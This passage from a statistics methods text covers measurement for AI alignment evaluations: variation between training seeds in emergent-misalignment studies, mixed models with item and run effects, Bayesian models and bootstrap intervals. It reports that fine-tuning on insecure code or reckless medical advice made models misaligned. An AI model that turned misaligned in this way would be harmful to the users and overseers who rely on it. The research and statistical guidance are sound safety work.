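| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | inconsistent |
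| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | none |

Five other models had no significant gap on either seed, and one had results for only one seed. Two of the 12 open models therefore count as consistent, and the same two qualify after a false discovery rate correction. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the average gap also rose with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012).

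Llama-3.3 shows most clearly why one run is not enough. A team that used only seed 200 would have reported that insecure code made this model significantly better aligned, while using only seed 100 would have brought it close to reporting the opposite. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.18, so the gaps for the two seeds differ by 2.8 times the standard error of their difference. This gives p = 0.005, or about 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the 11 models with two seeds.

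DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps differ by 1.36 points, almost twice as much. If all 720 completions per trained model counted, this is at least 3.6 standard errors, even with the widest possible spread of scores on a scale from 0 to 10. (These standard errors ignore both the pairing of prompts and the similarity of repeated completions, and the published results do not show which error is larger.)

### Significant on both seeds

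Requiring significance on both seeds protects against one unusual run. But as with any count of significant results, whether a run qualifies depends partly on how noisy its data are. Llama-3.1-70B's first gap was 0.99 and Qwen3-235B's was 1.02, yet only Qwen's was significant. Llama's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5, whereas Qwen's standard error cannot have been much above 0.3.

The standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base were even larger, at about 1.1 and 0.9. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions marked as code, which may have left few for this model. Its two gaps differ by less than one standard error of the difference, so there is no sign that the effect varied between runs. Their average of 1.8 is 2.6 standard errors above zero. The effect is therefore fairly clear for these particular trained models, although it counts as inconsistent under the rule.

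The rule also becomes harder to meet as a team collects more evidence. If each run has an 80% chance of showing a real effect, two runs will both show it 64% of the time, but five runs will all show it only 33% of the time. A better approach is to estimate the average gap across runs, with a confidence interval, and report how much the runs vary.

The study's main recommendation is early stopping, which means ending training before misalignment appears. For each run that showed the effect, the researchers found the last checkpoint without a significant gap. By that point, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. But a checkpoint may show no significant gap only because the test is weak. With a standard error of 0.9, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base could have had a gap of 1.7 points that was not significant.

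The stopping point also varied between runs. Qwen3-235B passed until step 24 of 40 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. A team that adopted step 24 after the first run would have got a significantly misaligned model from the second.

For GPT-4o, where intermediate checkpoints are not available, Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. That p-value accounts only for noise in the answers, not for how the result would vary if the training were repeated.

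In another experiment, fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced a significant gap in all 12 open models. The paper lists one result per model, but together these are good evidence for a general effect, because each came from separate training and all 12 are unlikely to have gone in the same direction by chance. The experiment does not show how much a second run of the same model would differ from the first.

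### A mixed model with items and runs

A mixed model is a regression that estimates the method's effect while treating items, runs or other groups as random draws from larger populations. Suppose a team compares training methods A and B on the same items, trains several models with each method, and samples several answers per item from every model. A linear mixed model for the score of one answer is:

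score = μ + βx + u(item) + v(item) × x + w(run) + e(answer)

Here x is −½ for an answer under method A and +½ for one under method B.

| Term | Meaning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| μ | average score over both methods | |
| β | average advantage of B over A | |
| u | item intercept: how much easier or harder this item is than average | σu |
| v | item-by-method slope: how much B's advantage on this item differs from the average | σv |
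| w | run effect: how much better or worse this trained model is than the average for its method | σw |
| e | what remains, mainly the randomness of a single answer | σe |

The model assumes that u, v, w and e each follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimates the four standard deviations. It can also estimate a correlation between u and v, which would arise if, for example, B helps most on the hardest items. In the R package lme4, the formula is `score ~ method + (1 + method | item) + (1 | run)`.

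Each run needs its own label. If a team numbers the runs 1 to 5 under both methods, the software will treat run 1 of A and run 1 of B as the same run. Much of the run variation will then seem to cancel in the comparison, as item difficulty does, and the standard error will be too small.

With one run per method, the observed difference between the methods includes the difference between their run effects, which cannot be separated from the method effect β. If B scores 8 points higher than A, B could truly be 8 points better, with both runs average, or the methods could be equally good, with a lucky run of B and an unlucky run of A.

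### The variance of the method contrast

The method contrast is the average score under B minus the average score under A. Suppose there are I items, K runs per method and R answers per item from each trained model. Each term contributes to the contrast as follows:

1. μ and the item intercepts cancel, because both methods answer the same items.
2. Each item's slope contributes ½v − (−½v) = v. The average of I slopes has variance σv²/I.
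3. The average of K run effects has variance σw²/K. The two methods have different runs, so their variances add up to 2σw²/K.
4. Each method has I × K × R answers. Their noise contributes σe²/(IKR) per method, or 2σe²/(IKR) in total.

The result is:

variance of the contrast = σv²/I + 2σw²/K + 2σe²/(IKR)

Only the middle term does not depend on the number of items or answers. For example, if σv = 0.2, σw = 0.05 and σe² = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then with 50 items, ten answers per item and one run per method, the three terms are 0.0008, 0.0050 and 0.0008. Their sum is 0.0066, which gives a standard error of 0.081, and variation between runs accounts for 76% of the variance.

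| Runs per method | Items | Answers per item and run | Total answers per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 500 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.044 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same two models barely reduces the standard error, and it would still be 0.076 with unlimited answers. Spreading the original 500 answers over five training runs reduces it to 0.051, although the team has to train more models.

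If the analysis ignores variation between training runs, adding answers or items can even raise the false positive rate for a claim about the method. With one run per method, the first design in the table would have a reported standard error of 0.040 and a false positive rate of about 33%. With 100 answers per item, the standard error would fall to 0.030 and the false positive rate would rise to 45%. With 500 items, the rate would be 73%. This happens because the interval narrows around the difference between the two trained models, which may not equal the difference between the methods.

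A run standard deviation of 0.05 is plausible but fairly high. On the same scale, the two seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's study give estimates of about 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3, though any estimate from two seeds is very rough. If method A is a system prompt, it has no training runs, so the middle term falls to σw²/K.

The formula leaves out item-by-run effects. A run may be unusually good on some items and unusually bad on others, as well as better or worse overall. These effects add a term 2σz²/(IK), where σz is their standard deviation. A team with several answers per item from each run can estimate σz by adding a random intercept for every combination of item and run.

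### Reading the output

Suppose the design with five runs, 50 items and ten answers gave these invented results:

| Output | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Method effect β | 0.080 (standard error 0.044) |
| Item intercepts σu | 0.25 |
| Item-by-method slopes σv | 0.20 |
| Runs σw | 0.05 |
| Residual σe | 0.45 |

Method B leads by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 17, so the data do not rule out equal performance. The standard deviation of the item intercepts describes the benchmark and does not affect this interval.

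The slopes have a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 8, so B would do worse than A on about 34% of items of this kind. The team should look at which items these are before recommending B. The run standard deviation is 5 points, so a new run of B would score below a new run of A about 13% of the time, even if the average advantage really is 8 points. This probability matters to a developer who plans to train one model and deploy it, and a p-value for the method effect doesn't provide it.

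### Pass/fail answers and perfect scores

When each answer either passes or fails, a logistic mixed model describes the probability p of a pass:

logit(p) = μ + βx + u(item) + v(item) × x + w(run)

The residual e disappears because the chance of passing or failing already accounts for the randomness of a single answer. The other terms mean the same as before, but are measured in logits.

Here β is the change for a typical item and a typical run. Like an average logit shift, it does not measure the change in the overall pass rate, so the team should calculate that change from the fitted model and report it first.

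A perfect score causes a more serious problem. Suppose A passes 45 of 50 answers and B passes all 50. The model's fit to the data keeps improving as β grows, so the best estimate is infinite. The software will usually stop at a large number with a very large standard error, so the standard test may find no significant difference even when the gap is wide.

The usual correction, which adds half a pass and half a failure, gives a finite difference of 2.5 logits. A Bayesian model can instead use a prior that makes extremely large effects unlikely. The team can also analyse pass rates directly, because a 10-point difference is finite on that scale. A linear mixed model of the pass/fail scores does this, but its standard error can be too small when one method's scores hardly vary. A paired interval designed for small samples, such as Bonett–Price, is safer when there is one answer per item and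 no need to model training runs.

### Six models on 1,497 questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that mixed models are closely related to paired tests and clustered standard errors. With two language models and one intercept per question, a mixed model gives exactly the same result as a paired t-test. With an intercept for each cluster, it reproduces Miller's clustered standard error for a single language model's average, as long as all questions in a cluster are equally correlated.

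Mandujano Reyes then compared six open language models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Their accuracies were close together, from 23.8% to 29.1%. The first analysis had an intercept for each subject but none for each question:

| Analysis | Standard error of a difference between two models |
|---|---|
| Mixed model, subject intercepts only | 0.0157 |
| Mixed model, subject and question intercepts | 0.0130 |
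| Paired test | 0.0128 |

Without the question intercepts, the mixed model lost nearly all the benefit of pairing. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did after. In the full mixed model, two of those three were also significant, and the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

The full model still lacks subject-by-model slopes, which matter for some claims. It gives each subject one intercept shared by all six language models, so this intercept cancels in any comparison between them. If one language model is particularly good at law and another at physics, their paired differences will be correlated within subjects. Miller's clustered formula for differences allows for this correlation, but the mixed model cannot without those slopes. The data also contain only one finished version of each language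 model, so a significant difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version would not show that instruction tuning has that effect in general.

NIST recommends considering logistic mixed models for similar reasons, and applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, when their assumptions held. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, which are hard to check on a 50-item benchmark.

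The estimated variances can also help a team decide what data to collect. The models in NIST's analysis averaged roughly 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, but performance varied more between questions on word problems about small tables, and more between repeated answers to the same question on problems about logical fallacies. Under the variance formula, more variation between questions is a reason to write more items, while more variation between repeated answers is a reason to sample more answers. To compare two methods, though, the team needs the variance of the item-by-method slopes.

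### Leaving out the slopes

A mixed model can still give far too many false positives if it has the wrong random effects. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, simulated psychology experiments in which 24 people responded to items under two conditions. The difference between conditions was zero on average but varied across people and items.

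| Random effects in the model | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 44% | 50% |
| Intercepts and slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% |

The model with only random intercepts assumes that the condition affects every person and every item equally. It therefore treats repeated responses as independent evidence about the average effect. It even had less power after adjustment for its false positives.

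The same thing happens on alignment benchmarks. In the example above, suppose A and B are two system prompts, so there are no training runs. With 50 items and ten answers per item, leaving out the slopes would give a false positive rate of about 16%, and with 100 answers per item the rate would be about 54%.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used mixed models to study how conditions such as search affect answers on safety benchmarks. It describes a random intercept for each prompt but mentions no random slopes. If search helped more on some prompts than others, which seems likely, the p-values would be too small for a claim about new prompts. They could still be about right for a claim about only the benchmark's own prompts.

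### Models that are too complex for the data

Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random effect that the design allows. Critics reply that small datasets often cannot support it. The fitting procedure may fail to converge or produce a singular fit, in which it estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues that convergence failures usually mean that the model is too complex for the data, and that better software will not solve this.

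Maximal models can also have less power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 items in which the slopes did not vary. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for a model with only random intercepts, and its false positive rate was 3% instead of 5%. They suggest starting with the maximal model and removing terms that the data do not support. They set a lenient threshold of p = 0.2 for keeping a term, so that a real source of variation is less likely to be removed.

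This is a good argument when slopes are small, but alignment methods probably affect items quite differently. In the steering experiments by Braun and colleagues, for example, about a third of questions moved in the wrong direction. Allowing for item slopes can also reduce power only slightly. In the example with 50 items, ten answers and no training runs, suppose that B's true advantage is 8 points and the slopes do not vary. A paired t-test on item averages, which allows for slopes automatically, would have 79% power, compared with 81% for an analysis that correctly leaves slopes out.

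A singular fit is weak evidence that the slopes are zero, but researchers sometimes respond to one by removing every slope. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a study of word recognition, did so because it had only 24 items for each direction of translation. A better first step is to remove only the correlation between intercepts and slopes, which left the false positive rate unchanged in the simulations by Barr and colleagues. If the model still fails, the team can average the answers for each item and use a paired t-test, which has no convergence problem.

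Singular fits can also hide variation between runs or clusters. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the questions were clustered, but a mixed model estimated both random variances as zero and so gave the same result as a model with no random effects. A team should therefore check the estimated variances before trusting the standard error.

### Too few runs to estimate their variation

Even with two or three runs per method, the estimate of σw is very imprecise. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between run averages extends from about half the estimate to six times it. In the running example, the software also has a 13% chance of estimating σw as zero, and the team would then be back to an analysis that ignores runs. With five runs per method, that chance is about 0.2%.

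A t-distribution with suitable degrees of freedom widens the interval to account for this imprecision. The margins below use the Satterthwaite approximation, which gives fewer degrees of freedom when the largest part of the variance comes from a few runs.

| Runs per method | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | about 19 points |
| 3 | 0.052 | about 12 points |
| 5 | 0.044 | about 9 points |
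| 10 | 0.037 | about 7 points |

The third run is worth much more than the standard error alone suggests, because it also improves the estimate of σw.

Schreiber and Goldstein's two consistent models show how little two seeds can establish on their own. DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 average 3.74, with a standard error of 0.68. But with one degree of freedom, the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, so the interval runs from −4.9 to 12.4, and its upper end exceeds the largest gap the scale allows. For Qwen3-235B, whose gaps were almost equal, the interval runs from −0.1 to 2.3.

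The other models also show how much the gap varies between seeds, so it would be wrong to conclude that neither effect is real. If this variation is equal in every model, the 11 models with two seeds give a pooled standard deviation of 0.53 with 11 degrees of freedom. The interval then becomes 2.9 to 4.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.3 to 1.9 for Qwen3-235B. Llama-3.1-70B, which failed the rule of significance on both seeds, gets an interval of 0.7 to 2.4.

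These intervals apply only to the 240 prompts in the benchmark, which both seeds shared. The assumption of equal variation is also too simple, since some models had much noisier scores than others. A hierarchical model can let the variation differ between models while still using all of them to estimate its typical size.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a quantity is before the team sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the team can calculate the probability that B is better than A. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, related quantities such as run effects or subject scores share a distribution, so estimates based on little data move towards the group average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

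Arawjo, whose own software uses conventional confidence intervals, says that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference in small studies. Bayesian intervals can also be read the way people tend to misread confidence intervals, as statements about where the true value probably lies. When there are few runs, the team can also benefit from basing its prior for σw on earlier training experiments. The interval for β then automatically includes the uncertainty in σw.

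The UK AI Security Institute has published software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model instead gives an overall score midway between the scores for the two subjects, which is a more sensible quantity to estimate if the two subjects matter equally.

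The paper presents its Bayesian intervals as more cautious than conventional standard errors, but its example does not support this. The Bayesian 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 49%, and the conventional one from 44% to 50%. The paper's chart makes the conventional result look more certain because it shows one standard error, which gives an interval of only about 68%.

The example models also use counts of correct answers by subject and have no effects for individual questions, so comparisons between two language models lose the benefit of pairing. HiBayES can fit more detailed models, and a team comparing alignment methods should add the item intercepts, slopes and run effects described above.

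Luettgau and colleagues also recommend comparing the two models' intervals, treating the models as different if the intervals do not overlap and as equivalent if one lies completely inside the other. The test for equivalence is unsafe. An interval from 30% to 70% lies inside one from 20% to 80%, but the true scores could easily be 30 points apart. The test for a difference misses real differences, because two intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. It is better to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference and, for a claim of equivalence, the probability that the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

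The prior matters most when data are scarce. In the example with two subjects, the prior puts 95% probability on a standard deviation between subjects below 0.2 logits, although the observed scores differ by about 1.8 logits. This mismatch hardly affects the result with thousands of answers, but with ten answers per subject, the same prior would pull the two scores much too close together. Similarly, a prior for σw concentrated near zero would make a method comparison look more certain than it is, so the team should repeat the analysis with a wider prior.

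Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used HiBayES in alignment research. An AI agent examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment, and tried to work out what each had been trained to do. LLM judges graded its answers from 1 to 5. They estimated the effects of several factors at once with an ordered logistic model, which respects the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them. Access to information from the models' activations clearly raised the grades, while the choice between two agents or among three judges made no clear difference.

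### When a team can afford only one run

No prior can replace a second training run, because with one run per method the posterior for σw depends almost entirely on the prior. The team can still report how much run variation it would take to overturn its result. Suppose B leads by 15 points, with a standard error of 4 points from items and answers. The 95% interval for the method effect excludes zero as long as

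1.96 × √(0.04² + 2σw²) < 0.15

which is true if σw is below 4.6 points. For a lead of 10 points, the limit is 2.2 points.

The team can then compare this limit with published results. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the scores of five training runs spanned 9 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, the 15-point lead would remain significant but the 10-point lead would not. The team could describe the 10-point lead as a difference between two trained models, or spend its remaining budget on more training runs instead of more answers.

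## Bootstrap intervals on small benchmarks: what simulations found

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement. It needs no formula for the standard error and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, so researchers often recommend it for small or awkward datasets. But a resample can contain only observed results, and a few dozen pass/fail items may not include rarer results. The bootstrap interval can then be far too narrow, or exclude zero when an exact test finds no significant difference.

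### Resampling items with both scores attached

The most common version for comparing two methods is the paired percentile bootstrap:

1. For each of the n items, keep the scores under methods A and B together.
2. Draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate B's average minus A's average over the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
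5. Sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Drawing separate items for A and B would lose the benefit of pairing.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the sources of chance that researchers resample. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares ways of producing training text for small language models, with ten training runs per method. Its bootstrap draws the same items for every method, then averages over the ten runs without resampling them. The intervals therefore describe only the models that the researchers trained, and would have to be wider to support a claim about the methods. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint separately for every task, and the resampling does not repeat that choice.

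### Four wins and no losses

Suppose methods A and B each answer 30 pass/fail items once. B passes four items that A fails, and the two methods get the same result on the other 26. B's pass rate is therefore higher by 4/30, or 13.3 percentage points.

A resample contains none of B's four wins with probability (26/30)³⁰, or 1.4%. This is less than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is one win in 30. The interval runs from 3.3 to 26.7 points and excludes zero, so a team would normally report a significant improvement.

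McNemar's exact test, which uses only the four discordant pairs, gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The less conservative mid-p version gives 0.0625, and the Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points.

The bootstrap result looks stronger because B had no losses on the 30 items, so no resample can contain one. B could still lose on other items. If B did worse than A on 9.5% of items of this kind, a sample of 30 would contain no losses about 5% of the time.

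With four wins and no losses, the bootstrap interval excludes zero regardless of the benchmark's size, because the chance that a resample contains no wins is at most e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The mid-p test requires five wins without a loss to reach p < 0.05, and the exact test requires six.

Even so, the bootstrap's overall false positive rate is about 4% when the methods are equally good and an average of four items in 30 are discordant. The rate is low because many samples have three or fewer discordant items, and then the interval always includes zero. The larger problem is that the interval often includes zero when the methods do differ.

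### Three reasons for narrow intervals

The first reason applies to any kind of score. The spread of the resampled means is slightly too small because it corresponds to a standard deviation calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1. The percentile method also doesn't account for the uncertainty in that standard deviation, whereas a t-test does so by using a larger multiplier. For normally distributed differences, the two effects together make the interval about 12% too narrow with 15 items, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100.

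These effects are enough to explain what Arawjo found for paired scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 1:

| Items | Coverage expected from these two effects | Coverage in Arawjo's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 94.5% |

When a team averages ten answers per item on 50 items, the percentile bootstrap interval is only slightly too narrow. The ordinary paired t interval had 95% coverage at every size and is the simpler choice.

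The second reason is that each item has a single pass/fail answer, so the resampled difference moves in steps of 1/n. When the two methods disagree on only a few items, the distribution of that difference is lopsided and depends heavily on which rare results the sample happened to include.

The third is that the interval has zero width when the methods get the same result on every item. Suppose A truly passes 90% of items and B 98%, and B passes everything that A passes. The methods will agree on every item in a sample of 15 29% of the time, and the bootstrap interval will then run from 0 to 0. With 30 items, this happens 8% of the time. Safety benchmarks often have pass rates this high.

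### Coverage when the true accuracy is known

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the researchers choose the true value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and used 10,000 resamples for every bootstrap interval.

The researchers compared the bootstrap with normal-theory intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, and found both too narrow. With 100 items, nominal 95% normal-theory intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In the paired comparisons, where they gave the two models' results a mostly positive correlation, both kinds of interval again contained the true value much less often than the nominal rate on small samples.

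Some of the shortfall comes from zero-width intervals. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every possible number of right answers is equally likely. With 100 items there are 101 possible scores, and two of them, 0 and 100, give a zero-width interval. These two scores account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points by which the intervals miss. With ten items, 18% of datasets give a zero-width interval.

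Arawjo's simulations covered more kinds of data. Those for paired pass/fail scores included pass rates from 2% to 98%, several levels of correlation, true differences from zero to 0.4 standard deviations, and some cases in which nearly every discordant item favours one method. A second set of simulations drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the average over the full benchmark as the true value.

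| Interval for paired pass/fail data | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 30 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real benchmarks, 15 items | Real benchmarks, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.1% | 72.4% | 87.9% | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 68.4% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
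| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Paired Bayesian | 98.6% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Arawjo concludes that no bootstrap reaches 95% coverage on paired pass/fail data even with 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on smaller benchmarks. The first claim holds for the simulated data, but on the real benchmarks three of the four versions exceeded 95% at 100 items. The simulated averages are lower partly because they include so many extreme cases. The real-benchmark figures are therefore more relevant to a team whose methods pass 60% and 70% of items, and the extreme cases to one whose methods pass 95% and 99%. With 15 items, the bootstrap did badly on both the simulated and the real data.

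Coverage was low mostly when the methods truly differed. When the true difference was zero, the percentile interval wrongly excluded zero only 2.3% of the time. A zero-width interval at zero is correct only if the methods are equally good, so a simulation that measured only false positives would have missed most of the undercoverage.

### The disagreement about Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, including a paired version for comparing two models. Arawjo tested that version and preferred Bonett–Price.

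The Bayesian method starts from a prior in which each model's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the two models' results are probably positively correlated. It draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies and correlation from this prior and weights each by how probable it makes the observed results. The interval comes from the weighted percentiles of the difference in accuracy.

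In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumes. A correctly calculated Bayesian interval then has the intended coverage on average by definition, so those experiments are much harder on the other methods. When the data did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal-theory ones, which is better evidence for them. The comparison included normal-theory and bootstrap intervals but not Bonett–Price intervals.

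The two methods performed similarly in Arawjo's simulations. Average coverage was 97.4% for the Bayesian interval and 97.9% for Bonett–Price, and the Bayesian interval detected slightly more real differences (24% against 20%). Arawjo chose Bonett–Price mainly because its coverage in the worst setting was higher, at 91.7% against 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. With 300 repetitions per setting, a single coverage estimate has a standard error of more than 1 point, so 2.7 points is a small difference to base the choice on.

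More seriously, Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. In the same simulations, a Bayesian test for paired pass/fail data also got worse as the benchmark grew, with a false positive rate of 2.1% at 20 items and 9.4% at 100. The cause is probably the calculation rather than the Bayesian approach. As data accumulate, fewer of the 10,000 random draws fall close to the plausible values, so a handful of draws determine the interval. More draws or a better sampling algorithm should fix this.

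There is less dispute about other kinds of data. Both studies support the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval for paired ratings. Bowyer and colleagues prefer their Bayesian model for clustered items, which Arawjo's simulations don't cover.

### The common advice to bootstrap

Arawjo cites guidance that suggests bootstrapping to researchers in human–computer interaction and software engineering, and Miller describes bootstrapped standard errors as common practice in language model evaluation. Miller considers them unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, and recommends the normal-theory formula instead. But on small pass/fail benchmarks, that formula has much the same coverage problem as the bootstrap, so switching to it doesn't help.

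Researchers can also get bootstrap intervals by default from their software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that turns a table of scores into a sentence giving the difference, a confidence interval and a p-value. It reports a bootstrap interval with every paired test, including McNemar's. For the example with four wins and no losses, the sentence could combine an interval that excludes zero with an exact p-value of 0.125. Chandrahas checked the intervals' coverage in only 200 simulated trials. The standard error of the coverage estimate is therefore about 1.5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a true coverage of 92%.

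In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small Gemma model sorted customer support tickets into categories using eight different prompts. Arawjo treated the results on 120 tickets as the truth and repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets at random. The percentile bootstrap interval for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in 88% of draws, and the BCa interval contained it in 82%.

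Correcting for multiple comparisons made the bootstrap's failure more obvious. The eight prompts form 28 pairs, and Arawjo widened the intervals so that all 28 should contain the true difference in 95% of draws. At least one bootstrap interval was wrong in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price intervals. The corrected bootstrap intervals depend on the extreme tails of the resampled differences, which 20 pass/fail results describe very poorly.

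Because of that caution, the Bonett–Price analysis could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80. The better interval therefore doesn't make a 20-item benchmark adequate, but it does show the team that it needs more items.

### What the other versions repair

The studentised bootstrap corrects for the missing t multiplier. For each resample, it subtracts the observed mean from the resampled mean and divides by the standard error of that resample. The percentiles of these ratios replace 1.96 in the usual formula. This works well for continuous scores, with coverage between 94% and 95% for 15 or more items in Arawjo's simulations. On pass/fail data, some resamples contain no discordant pair, so their standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined.

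The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap shifts the two percentiles to adjust for a skewed distribution and for resampled means that tend to fall on one side of the observed mean. This doesn't fix the interval's narrowness, and it can make the interval worse when the sample is too small to measure skew reliably. In the example with four wins, the lower end of the BCa interval is still 3.3 points.

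The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every resampled value, which fills the gaps between discrete scores and widens the interval. For continuous scores and ratings, its coverage was 95% or slightly more at every benchmark size, but it stayed near 96% as the benchmark grew instead of settling at 95%. The noise is usually scaled to the spread of the data, so it is zero and doesn't widen the interval when every item has the same score.

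The Bayesian bootstrap gives each item a random positive weight instead of redrawing items. It differs from the Bayesian intervals above, despite its name. Because no weight is zero, a single win with no losses is enough for the interval to exclude zero. When the methods being compared were equally good on pass/fail items, this happened in 28% of Arawjo's simulated comparisons.

The cluster bootstrap corrects for dependence between related answers by resampling whole clusters, such as a question with all its paraphrases, but it needs many clusters. With six equal clusters, as with the six fields in the test of tool-call safety, the percentile interval would be about 30% narrower than a t interval on the cluster averages. With that study's 42 scenarios as clusters, it would be only about 4% narrower.

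### Intervals by type of data

Arawjo recommends these methods for 15 to 100 items:

| Score for each item | Interval for one method's average | Interval for a paired difference | Test of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | logit-t | logit-t | Wilcoxon |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | logit-t | Bayesian normal-inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon |

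The logit-t interval is a t interval that uses a logit transformation to stay inside the possible range of scores. The normal-inverse-gamma interval assumes roughly normal ratings, with a weak prior on their mean and variance.

For a pass rate p on n items, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model passes all 20 items, this method gives an interval from 84% to 100%, while the normal-theory and bootstrap intervals both run from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions.

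When the claim is about an average, the paired t-test is a better default than the recommended Wilcoxon test because it tests the mean. It also did just as well in Arawjo's simulation, with a false positive rate of 4.9% and a power of 54% on continuous scores. To measure false positives on real data, Arawjo randomly swapped the two methods' scores on each item, which makes the paired differences symmetric around zero. The simulation therefore couldn't detect the Wilcoxon test's tendency to report a difference when the differences are skewed but average zero.

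No method in the table is reliable in every setting. On continuous scores, coverage fell as low as 86.7% for both the t and logit-t intervals, and 82.3% for the percentile bootstrap.

### Statistics without a simple formula

The bootstrap is more useful when the estimand is not an average. Suppose method A gives harmful answers 10% of the time and method B 6%, and a developer wants to report B's relative reduction of 40%. The developer can't average the reduction across items, because many items will have no harmful answers under A and their reductions would require dividing by zero. With the bootstrap, the developer can redraw the items many times, each time recalculating both overall rates and the relative reduction from them.

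Medians and composite scores are similar. A safety index may be the lowest of five category scores, or the product of a refusal rate and a helpfulness rating. Resampling whole items preserves the relation between the parts. Arawjo's own software bootstraps two measures jointly when a user wants to weigh performance against cost or speed.

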